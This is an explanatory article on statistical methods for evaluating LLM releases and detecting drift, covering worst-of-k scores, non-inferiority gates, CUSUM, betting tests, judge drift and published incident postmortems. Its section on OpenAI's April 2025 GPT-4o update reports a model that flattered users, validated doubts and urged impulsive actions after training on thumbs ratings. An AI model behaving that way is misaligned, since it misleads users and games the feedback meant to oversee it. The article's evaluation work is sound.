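| | Every reply scores 0.80 | The same 20 prompts always go wrong | Every prompt goes wrong one time in ten |
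|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation of all replies | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Variance between items | 0 | 0.044 | 0 |
| Variance within items | 0 | 0 | 0.044 |
| Replies below 0.5 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Average worst score of five replies | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

If the same 20 prompts always fail, someone should look for a missing instruction or policy. If every prompt fails occasionally, customers who ask the same question will get different service. The team can't distinguish these cases with only one answer per prompt. Scores can vary substantially between answers to the same prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10.56% to 33.70% of the variance in creativity scores to this variation.

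The last row of the table is a worst-of-*k* score, which takes the lowest score among *k* answers to each item and averages these across items. It tends to fall as *k* rises, so *k* has to stay the same across releases. For pass/fail scores, an item passes only if all *k* answers pass.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, applied this idea to different wordings of the same question. Llama 3 8B and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged within 0.1 points of each other on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. But the older model was 10.0 points ahead on getting all five wordings right, and the newer one was 9.3 points ahead on getting at least one right. The two measures ranked the models in opposite orders in 53% of 118 pairs with nearly equal averages. A customer usually asks once and acts on the answer, so the shop should care more about consistent success.

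Low quantiles also draw attention to bad replies. The 10th percentile, the score that a tenth of replies fall below, can be erratic when scores form two clusters, as they do here. It would be 0.87 if 9% of replies were bad and 0.17 if 11% were. The share of replies below a fixed mark, such as 0.5, is the better measure for a trend because it would rise only from 9% to 11%.

Variance needs care near the top of the scale. On a 0-to-1 scale with mean *m*, the variance can't exceed

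m × (1 − m)

which is 0.16 for a mean of 0.80 and 0.0475 for a mean of 0.95. Suppose the variance falls from 0.04 to 0.02 as the mean rises from 0.80 to 0.95. The replies look more consistent, but the variance has gone from 25% of its maximum to 42%. A few bad replies may now account for most of it. Single pass/fail results always have the maximum variance for their mean, so the variance adds nothing to the pass rate.

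### Items that change in opposite directions

The mean and overall spread do not show whether the same items still succeed. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the term negative flip for an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They studied five updates of small open models, and average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points in each. Even so, each new model failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 programming problems that the old one had solved.

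Those counts came from one answer per model, so some flips could be noise. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) collected ten answers per model to each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. He counted a question as changed if accuracy on it moved by more than a threshold based on the variation between repeated answers.

| Update | Change in mean | Items that improved | Items that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
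| Llama 3 to 3.1 | +1.6 points | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.8 points | 15.3% | 12.7% |

The newer Llama did worse in physics and the newer Qwen did worse in law, although both did better overall. But the threshold for counting an item as changed was the same for every item and low enough to include a change of two correct answers in ten. If a model gets a question right half the time, its score on that question can easily change that much by chance. Many of the changes were much larger, but the number of items on which Qwen got worse was no higher than randomly swapping the version labels could produce.

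The shop can count the items whose four-answer average moved by at least 0.2. With the noise figures assumed earlier, about nine of its 200 items would move that much by chance alone. If thirty did, that would be a reason to read the replies, even if the mean hadn't changed.

### Drawing the trend

The main line on the plot should be the paired difference from a fixed baseline release, with a 95% interval around each point. Plotting only the means can hide a real drop. With four answers per item and the earlier variances, tone scores of 0.80 and 0.77 each have an interval of about ±0.022, so the intervals overlap. The paired difference is −0.03 ± 0.016, and this interval excludes zero.

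A fixed baseline also exposes slow declines. Five successive drops of 0.01 would each look like noise when compared with the previous release, but the total drop of 0.05 would stand out against the baseline. The team should keep the baseline's stored scores and replies for as long as it uses the plot.

Each dimension and each topic needs its own panel. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) tried 25 programming prompts on several Claude models and found that authentication and database tasks stayed stable while tasks with structured output often broke. They ran the tests by hand with three to five attempts per prompt, so this illustrates how topics can differ without measuring how often they do.

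Topic panels are noisier. If the shop's 200 prompts divide equally among refunds, deliveries, billing and account access, each topic has 50 prompts and an interval twice as wide, about ±0.033 for tone. Four topics and three dimensions make 12 panels. If these were independent, at least one interval would exclude zero 46% of the time when nothing had changed. The team should read the replies behind a surprising panel before treating it as a regression.

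The chart should mark every change of judge, rubric, parser or items with a vertical line, and show both series where they overlap. A smaller panel below can show the share of replies scoring under 0.5 and the number of items that changed.

### How far scores move between model releases

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, asked whether a buyer can learn much about a model's successor from the model's own score. They tested three generations each of the open model lines Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on five benchmarks covering truthfulness, fairness and safety. Every model answered the same 200 items per benchmark under three prompt templates.

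Scores moved by an average of 8.0 percentage points between neighbouring generations, ignoring direction. In simulations of models that never changed, random error alone moved scores by an estimated 2.2 points. Of the 40 changes, 19 (47.5%) were downward. Qwen2.5 scored lower than Qwen2 on all five benchmarks, and the score on the truthfulness test fell from 51.3% to 24.7%.

These were multiple-choice and yes/no tests, four of them in non-standard versions, so the results are weak evidence of how much free-text qualities such as tone change. The models were also small, and three of the eight generation steps changed the model's size as well as its training. Excluding those three lowers the average change only to 7.7 points. The noise estimate assumes the answers are independent, although every model saw the same items. The researchers couldn't run a paired test because they hadn't kept the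 item-level results. They present the 2.2 figure as a yardstick, not a significance test. Even so, the results are a good reason to re-test a system when its underlying model changes.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of such changes, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 at a time when many users suspected that ChatGPT was getting worse. In the paper's first version, as quoted in Futurism's *Model Behavior*, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

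In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They saw a change in the model's behaviour but no evidence that it had lost an ability.

In the revised paper, which uses 500 primes and 500 composites, accuracy falls from 84.0% in March to 51.1%. The March figure is well above guessing, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's reply. This is probably because they left out composites with a factor below 30, while the revised paper drew composites at random, and more than half of the composites in that range are even. The drop was therefore 95 points, 33 points or close to nothing, depending on which numbers were in the test.

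Formatting caused a similar dispute about code. Chishti and colleagues cite the study's finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the June version added text around the code, and that the test didn't check whether the code was correct. The extra text would break a program that ran the output automatically, but a person could still copy out the code. Separate scores for format and correctness would have shown which had changed.

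The study did not find a uniform decline, as GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on the prime-number test. Zou, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

### Deciding whether to ship

A release gate is a rule that blocks a release if its scores are too low. Many gates compare the mean with a fixed threshold. *LLM regression testing*, a guide from the evaluation software vendor Langfuse, suggests a threshold of 0.8 when the baseline is 0.88, so that normal variation doesn't block a release. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each dimension, such as 80% for task success and 95% for safety.

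A fixed threshold can miss a real drop in the mean score. With a threshold of 0.80 and a standard error of 0.014, a release whose true mean has fallen from a baseline of 0.88 to 0.83 will still pass about 98% of the time. The same threshold can also block a release that is exactly as good as the baseline. If the baseline is 0.81, such a release will fail about one time in four.

A non-inferiority test asks instead whether the new release is at most slightly worse than the old one. The team agrees on a tolerated loss before it sees the scores, and ships only if

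paired difference − 1.645 × standard error > −tolerated loss

The left side is the lower bound of the difference. With the factor 1.645, a release whose true loss exceeds the tolerance has at most about a 5% chance of being shipped. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends this kind of test when a candidate has other advantages, such as lower cost, and only needs to be about as good. The shop's shorter system prompt is an example.

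Suppose the shop tolerates a drop of up to 0.03 in the tone score and measures a difference of −0.01. With one answer per item, the standard error is 0.0148 and the lower bound is −0.034, so the release doesn't ship. With four answers per item, the standard error falls to 0.0084 and the lower bound is −0.024, so the release ships.

Teams sometimes reverse the non-inferiority test and ship a new release unless it is significantly worse. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) explains that this is dangerous because a noisier evaluation makes the rule easier to pass. In the paper's example, the true loss is 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. The reversed rule ships the release 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority test ships it less than 0.1% of the time.

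They also simulated updates in which one of 32 groups of items had a loss just beyond the tolerance. Under the reversed rule, adjusted for the number of groups, the update shipped in 99.7% of trials. It shipped in 40.9% under a rule based only on the measured differences, and in 2.6% under the non-inferiority test.

This protection also causes some good releases to fail when there is little data. With the shop's figures, a release exactly as good as the old one would pass 65% of the time with one answer per item and 97% with four. If each of the four topics had to pass separately with the same tolerance, such a release would pass all four only about 10% of the time, even with four answers per item. The shop could apply the gate to each dimension as a whole and use a wider tolerance for topics. In Zhang and colleagues' trial with small image classifiers, every candidate failed the gate because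 there were only 35 to 37 test examples per class.

If the team tries many prompts on the same items and ships any that passes the gate, one will eventually pass by luck. In a simulation with 100 candidates, all slightly too harmful to ship, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Correcting for the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The team could also use a separate set of items to choose one candidate, then test only that one at the gate.

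Tolerated losses can add up too. Four releases that each lose 0.03 would lower the tone score by 0.12 without any of them breaking the rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with a fixed reference or setting a limit on the total loss. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which describes a system that trains successive versions of a small model, blocks a candidate if its accuracy drops by more than 0.05 on any earlier release's test suite. This check catches accumulated losses but doesn't allow for random error in the measured drop.

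A fixed minimum is still useful alongside the comparison, because a release can be no worse than its predecessor and still be bad. Some failures also need their own limit. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that a system should treat severe harms as hard constraints, so that good performance elsewhere can't compensate for them. The shop's pass/fail check for false promises about money would be one such constraint.

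## How is drift told apart from noise and from a change in the judge?

Scores can change between releases even if the shop changes nothing. A provider may update the model behind the assistant or the judge, and customers may start asking about different things. So the shop runs its eval suite every week and looks for drift, a lasting change in the distribution of scores. When a score is low, the team has to decide whether chance explains it and, if not, whether the replies, the requests or the judge changed.

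### Why frequent testing produces false alarms

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm on one check in 20 when nothing has changed. Over 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

A team that tests three dimensions every week makes 156 checks a year and should expect about eight false alarms. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that a test designed for a single fixed-size sample will eventually raise a false alarm if a team keeps repeating it on an endless stream of data, however stable the model is.

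Testing each check at the 0.25% level would keep the total risk of a false alarm over 20 checks to about 5%. But the team would have to fix the number of checks in advance, and would miss more real drops at each one. Testing each week separately also wastes information, since four slightly low scores in a row are better evidence of a problem than any one of them.

### Control charts and CUSUM

A control chart plots each score against limits that the team sets in advance, often three standard errors either side of a baseline. Suppose the shop's baseline for tone is 0.78, and the run-to-run standard error is 0.01 when the model answers each of the 200 prompts once. The limits are then 0.75 and 0.81.

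This rule catches sudden, large drops but is slow to catch small, lasting ones. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", adds up the shortfalls instead. It goes back to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page on continuous inspection. After each run, the team calculates

S = max(0, previous S + baseline − score − k)

where *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually half the drop that the team wants to detect. Runs well above the baseline push S back towards zero, and the max keeps a long good spell from building up credit that would hide a later decline. With *k* = 0.005 and an alarm when S exceeds 0.04, six weekly scores give:

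| Run | Score | Baseline − score − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.775 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.768 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.765 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.770 | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.760 | 0.015 | 0.037 |
| 6 | 0.762 | 0.013 | 0.050 |

CUSUM raises an alarm on the sixth run. The three-standard-error rule never triggers, because the lowest score, 0.760, is only two standard errors below the baseline. S was last at zero after the first run, which suggests that the decline began around the second.

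If the scores are normally distributed and the baseline is exact, this CUSUM raises a false alarm about once in 340 runs and detects a lasting drop of 0.01 after about eight runs on average. A simple limit with the same false-alarm rate would take about 25 runs to detect the same drop. Both detect a drop of 0.03 in about two runs.

The baseline has to be accurate, because any error in it enters the sum on every run. If the true mean was 0.77 all along, the shop will get a false alarm about every eight runs. Even an error of 0.0025, which is typical after averaging 16 baseline runs, shortens the average gap between false alarms from about 340 runs to about 75.

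The team can also set the alarm level by simulation. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) applies CUSUM to a model's decisions and chooses alarm levels so that no more than 5% of unchanged streams trigger an alarm. The shop could do the same by scoring many runs of one release and drawing simulated histories from those scores.

*Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) extends control charts to groups of AI agents. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) cites that paper when warning that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that learn after deployment.

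### Betting against "nothing has changed"

A CUSUM still raises a false alarm eventually. An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising one, however often the team checks the results. It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

Suppose 80% of replies used to pass a tone check. The test starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.8 after each failure and multiplies it by 0.8 after each pass. If 20% of replies still fail, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

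0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1

If failures become more common, the stake tends to grow. With 40% of replies failing, it typically reaches 20 after about 30 replies.

By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts a fair game with a stake of 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, the gambler could make a profit on average by stopping at 20, and the game would not be fair. An alarm at 20 therefore limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% over the whole life of the monitor.

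For graded scores, each new score multiplies the stake by

1 + λ × (baseline − score)

where *λ* is the size of the bet. The test has to choose *λ* before it sees the score, and keep it small enough that the stake can't become negative. The pass/fail example uses *λ* = 1.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not the time taken to detect a real change. If failures rise only to 25%, a bet of this size typically shrinks the stake even though the assistant has got worse. With a bet about a third as large, the stake would reach 20 after roughly 400 replies. The stake also shrinks while the assistant is performing normally. After 100 normal replies, it would typically be about 0.002, and detecting a rise to 40% failures would then take about 90 replies instead of 30. Practical versions reduce this problem by setting *λ* from earlier scores, so that the bets stay small until there is some evidence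 of a change.

In Farran's tests on simulated data, an anytime-valid monitor detected changes about as often as the best alternatives, but it was much slower when the change affected only part of the data.

### Three sources of drift

A real change in the scores can come from the system, the judge or the users' requests. The shop can tell these apart by tracking the judge's scores on three sets of answers: an anchor set (fixed answers with frozen human scores), fresh replies to the fixed eval suite, and a random sample of live replies.

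| What changed | Anchor set | Fixed eval suite | Live replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | Scores move | Scores move | Scores move |
| The system | Steady | Scores move | Scores move |
| User requests | Steady | Steady | Scores move |

The team should look at the anchors first. If their scores have moved, the team can't interpret the other two sets until it has re-scored some stored replies with the changed judge, as it would after a planned change. If the anchors are steady and the eval suite's scores have fallen, the assistant has got worse. If only the live scores have fallen, customers are probably asking different questions. A fault on a topic the suite doesn't cover would look the same, so someone should also read the low-scoring replies.

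Because providers may update or retire models without notice, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, recommend validating judges repeatedly.

### Deciding whether to blame the system or the judge

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, automates the choice between system and judge with two betting tests that run in parallel.

The main test checks whether the assistant's mean score has fallen more than 0.05 below its starting level for at least one combination of topic and dimension. It is a betting test that combines scores from a cheap judge, which scores every reply, and a stronger judge, which scores a random 30% of them.

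The anchor test checks whether the stronger judge has changed. At every fifth reply, the judge re-scores one of 200 anchor answers, picked at random. The test uses bets to detect a change, in either direction, in the gap between the judge's score and the human score. A constant bias doesn't affect the result, because the test compares the gap with its starting value. A worse assistant can't affect the gap either, because the anchor answers already exist.

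Each test is allowed a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm. With six topics and five dimensions, the main test makes 30 bets at once, so one of its stakes has to reach 300. The anchor test makes ten bets and needs a stake of 100. A simple rule then assigns the blame:

- If neither test raises an alarm, nothing has drifted.
- If the anchor test raises an alarm before the main test, or within a set waiting period after it, the judge has drifted.
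- If the main test raises an alarm and the anchor test stays silent through the waiting period, the system has drifted.

The waiting period is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the assistant's scores, and the main test may detect the drop before the anchor test does. If only the assistant has changed, the chance of wrongly attributing the change to the judge is at most 10%, because that requires a false alarm on the anchors. The chance of wrongly attributing a change in the judge to the assistant has no such limit, because it depends on which test is faster.

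Li tested this on about 1,500 items each from HelpSteer2, a set of assistant answers with human ratings, and TL;DR, a set of rated summaries. Every condition had 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items, with any change starting at item 300. The table shows how many streams got the right verdict.

| Change | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Worse answers in one topic | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
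| New judge version | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter judge prompt | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

For the new version of the judge, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the smaller but newer Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was more lenient by up to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. On HelpSteer2, the median alarm came 498 items after the change. Two of the 60 alarms probably came before it, since a separate comparison gives the detection rate as 97%. The method never attributed this change to the system, partly because its main test detects only falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them.

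The stricter prompt was a harder test. It told the judge to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. This lowered scores on four of the five HelpSteer2 dimensions by 0.04 to 0.15, enough to make a healthy assistant look worse. The method was right in 110 of the 120 streams with a waiting period of 300 items, but in only 91 with a period of 50.

In half of those 120 streams, the answers also actually got worse. Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict there too, because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. A team that got this verdict would still have to check the assistant after fixing the judge.

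With too few anchors, the method can attribute a change in the judge to the system. With 50 anchors and a re-scoring at every 20th item, it did so in 48 of 60 cases where the only change was that Li had artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25. The main test detected the lower scores long before the anchor test had enough data.

Li also compared the betting test on anchor scores with a rolling z-test, which compares recent anchor scores with the baseline at the 5% level after every new score. The z-test raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of unchanged TL;DR streams, while the betting test did so on 3% of each. When the z-test detected a change, it was faster, but 16 of its 60 alarms on HelpSteer2 came before the change happened.

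A calibrated Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, kept false alarms to 8% on HelpSteer2 but detected the new judge version in only 8% of streams. The test might have done better with a different allowance for small shifts.

These experiments are semi-synthetic. Real models produced the scores for the new version and the stricter prompt, but Li stored them in advance and switched from one set to the other at item 300. To simulate a worse assistant, Li drew answers on one topic from a pool that the strong judge had rated low and the cheap judge had rated high. All 60 streams also reuse the same items. The results therefore show that the method can work, but not how often it would be right about a live product.

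The shop can use a simpler version, because it scores in weekly batches. It could have the judge re-score all 200 anchors every week and compare the results with its original scores. With the judge noise assumed earlier, a variance of 0.005, the standard error of the difference would be

√(2 × 0.005 / 200) = 0.007

so a shift of 0.03 would be about four standard errors. The team doesn't need the human scores to see that the judge has moved, but they show whether it has moved closer to people's judgments or further away. If the shop changes its house style, people will have to score the anchors again, or the old scores will make a correct judge look wrong.

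### Why one topic can vanish in the average

Suppose factuality on refund questions falls by 0.08 and the shop's other three topics stay the same. If each topic has the same number of prompts, the overall mean falls by only 0.02. With standard errors of 0.01 for the overall mean and 0.02 for one topic, the drop is two standard errors in the overall mean and four in the refund scores. With *T* equal topics, a drop in one topic is √*T* times as many standard errors in that topic's scores as in the overall mean.

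Li found the same effect in a milder simulated decline. A test on each dimension's overall mean never detected the decline, whether the strong judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of items. Tests on separate topics detected it in half the streams at 20% and in nearly three-quarters at 30%. The 0.05 tolerance may be part of the reason the overall test missed it. If one of six equal topics falls by 0.25, the overall mean falls by about 0.04, which a test with that tolerance would treat as no change.

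Running more separate tests requires a stricter alarm level for each, but in this case the clearer signal far outweighed that drawback. Li's anchor test doesn't divide the anchors by topic, so it could take longer to detect a judge that became stricter only about refunds.

### Cheap checks that the model has changed

A team can also check directly whether the model has changed, without scoring any replies. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the letter "x" and asked for one token of output, along with the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens (log probabilities).

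These values vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over neighbouring windows of 24 requests. They recorded a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average difference.

They checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one provider's service for one model. Not every endpoint was available throughout, and the average tracking time was under three months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. None of the suspected changes were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

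Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that examine the model's written answers. The shop could therefore afford to watch both the assistant's model and the judge's model, if the endpoints return log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

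An alarm doesn't show what changed or whether the answers got worse. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training, which would probably make no difference to a customer. One of the 37 suspected changes altered the text of the tokens but not their probabilities, and the researchers think it was a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly.

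The method can also miss a change that matters. If a provider made the model stop sooner, replies could get shorter while the first token stayed the same. The shop should therefore respond to an alarm by running the eval suite and re-scoring the anchors, and keep its weekly runs even when there are no alarms.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that needs only the output itself. The method looks for prompts where two possible first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other for such a prompt, and a tiny change in the model can break the tie.

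They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI confirmed one of them in its public changelog, which said it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters. Customers using the old name would have been getting the other model, and only an evaluation could have shown whether it was better or worse for their job.

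### When the requests change

Live scores can fall even if every kind of question gets the same quality of answer as before. Suppose delivery questions score 0.66 on average and all others score 0.82. If deliveries make up a quarter of requests, the live mean is 0.78. If a postal strike raises their share to half, it falls to 0.74. The team can check for this by recalculating the new mean with the old shares:

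0.25 × 0.66 + 0.75 × 0.82 = 0.78

The whole drop disappears, so the change came from the mix of topics. This works only for categories the team records. If delivery questions also become harder, some of the drop will remain.

Requests to language models change considerably over time. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied English prompts sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of prompts are alike, prompts from different periods scored 0.54, compared with 0.96 for random samples from the whole collection. In a small set the researchers read by hand, later prompts tended to be longer and more specific.

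Their 73% average loss is the share of head-to-head comparisons that small models lost to models trained on prompts more like the test prompts, averaged over differences in time, user group and location. It does not mean that quality fell by 73%. For time alone, models trained on older prompts lost about 44% of comparisons and won about 37%, a much smaller disadvantage.

A fixed eval suite can become unrepresentative of live traffic without any change in its scores. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) measured this at Microsoft, where privacy rules prevent staff from reading most user requests. A model labels each request on 21 features, such as its purpose, formality and length, and only the labels leave the protected system. For each feature, the researchers then compare how often each label occurs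 in live traffic and in the test set to find which kinds of request the test set lacks.

For requests to create Excel files, the hand-made test set scored 0.284 for alignment with live traffic, where 0 is no better than shuffling the labels' frequencies at random and 1 is a perfect match. A synthetic set designed to match live traffic scored 0.917. On a five-point scale, a judge rated the Excel assistant about 0.3 points lower on average on the matched set than on the hand-made one, and the accuracy rating fell from 4.29 to 3.71.

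The old set probably made the assistant look better than it was for typical users. But its makers designed it to cover the product's functions, not to reflect traffic, so the gap isn't all drift. Some of it may also come from differences between synthetic and real requests.

New kinds of request can also make a judge less accurate, even when the judge itself hasn't changed. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call this "judge drift" too in *PromptOps*. They tested judges on German and English e-commerce conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5, and abruptly changed the mix of good and bad replies partway through.

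The system had repeatedly revised one judge prompt to fit the earlier conversations. That prompt's typical error rose from 0.37 points before the change to 0.66 just after it, making it 12% less accurate than the original prompt. Further revisions on newer conversations brought the error down to 0.52, but they required an immediate human score for every conversation, which a shop wouldn't have.

An anchor set can't reveal this problem, because its answers come from the old requests. Each month, the shop could have people score a small random sample of recent replies and compare those scores with the judge's. If the judge misgrades a new kind of question, the shop should add some of those replies to the anchor set and start a new baseline from that date.

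## What have release evaluations caught and missed in practice?

Several companies have published accounts of releases that passed their tests and then disappointed users, and a few have described problems that their tests caught in time. These accounts can show how evaluations succeed and fail, but not how often, because they are not a representative sample. A company usually writes a postmortem because many users have complained, and it writes about a success to recommend a method or a product. Regressions that tests catch before release rarely become public, and declines that nobody notices go unreported.

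Figures that cover all of a company's tests are rare. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* gives some for A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different groups of users. About 12% of Spotify's tests end in a shipped improvement, and about 64% teach the team something useful. The 64% includes tests that ruled out an idea or refined a hypothesis as well as those that caught a regression, so the figures don't show how many changes made the product worse.

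### An update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal, a score that steers training towards some answers and away from others. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

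Before OpenAI released the update, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, because some were more worried about the new tone and style. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. It weighed the good results against the testers' unease and launched the update.

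The A/B test may have shared a bias with the training. OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs ratings among their metrics, and the update had trained the model partly to earn better thumbs ratings, so flattery could improve both the training score and the test results. The testers' impressions didn't depend on those ratings, so they deserved more weight than such vague feedback usually would.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is qualitative.

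### Server bugs that degraded some answers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how three infrastructure bugs, rather than a new model, intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

The first bug, on August 5, sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of August 31. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third bug sometimes made the system discard the most likely next token. This third bug depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

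Users began complaining in early August, but at first their reports looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. After a message was misrouted, follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the bad conversations, which made the bugs harder to reproduce.

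Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It fixed the routing, rolled back the other two changes, and replaced the approximate calculation behind the third bug with an exact one. It also added tests for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that distinguish working systems from broken ones more reliably. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, because a test on a separate system can't detect that customers' requests are going to the wrong servers.

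### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made to Claude Code, its coding assistant, in March and April 2026 that lowered the quality of Claude Code's work.

| In effect | Change | What testing showed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Lower default reasoning effort, to shorten waits | Slightly lower intelligence and much less delay on most tasks |
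| March 26 to April 10 | Deletion of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour; a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn | No problem in code reviews, automated tests or staff use |
| April 16 to April 20 | An instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more | No regression in the original evaluations |

Users found Claude Code forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code first.

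Anthropic's evaluations showed a small loss of quality from the first of the three issues, and Anthropic accepted it in return for faster answers. Users later said they would rather wait. More test items wouldn't have changed this decision, because the mistake was in deciding how much loss to tolerate. InfoQ writes that Anthropic's evaluations and staff use caught none of the three issues, which isn't quite right for the first one.

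The second issue went undetected because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. An unrelated change to how the product displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public build. Confirming the cause took more than a week.

Anthropic had tested the brevity instruction for several weeks before release. After the complaints, it ran a wider range of tests with individual lines of the system prompt taken out, to see how much each line mattered. On one test, the brevity instruction lowered the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3% each, which is less likely to be due to chance than a drop in only one model.

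Anthropic now says it will run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might reduce intelligence will also get a gradual rollout and a longer trial period, and more staff will use the exact build that customers have.

### Why the tests missed the problems

The three incidents suggest four general causes, and some of the faults had more than one.

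| Cause | Examples | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody scored the dimension | Sycophancy in GPT-4o | A separate evaluation, and a way for testers to block a release |
| Too little statistical power | The noisy evaluations of 2025; possibly the brevity instruction | More items, or more answers per item |
| A test setup unlike the product | Idle sessions; misrouted requests | Tests on the public build and production servers |
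| Overlapping changes on different slices of traffic | Both Anthropic incidents | Staggered releases, and separate scores for each slice |

A team can miss a drop even on a dimension it knows how to measure. The software company Omnea describes an early change to a system instruction that raised its summarisation score by about 8%. Two days later, the team noticed that tool-call accuracy had dropped by 11%. Scoring both dimensions in the same run would have shown the trade-off immediately.

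Statistical power is harder to judge from outside. Suppose a coding assistant passes 70% of items and a new instruction lowers that to 67%. If the variance of a paired difference is near *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.21, the earlier sample-size formula gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.21 / 0.03² ≈ 1,830
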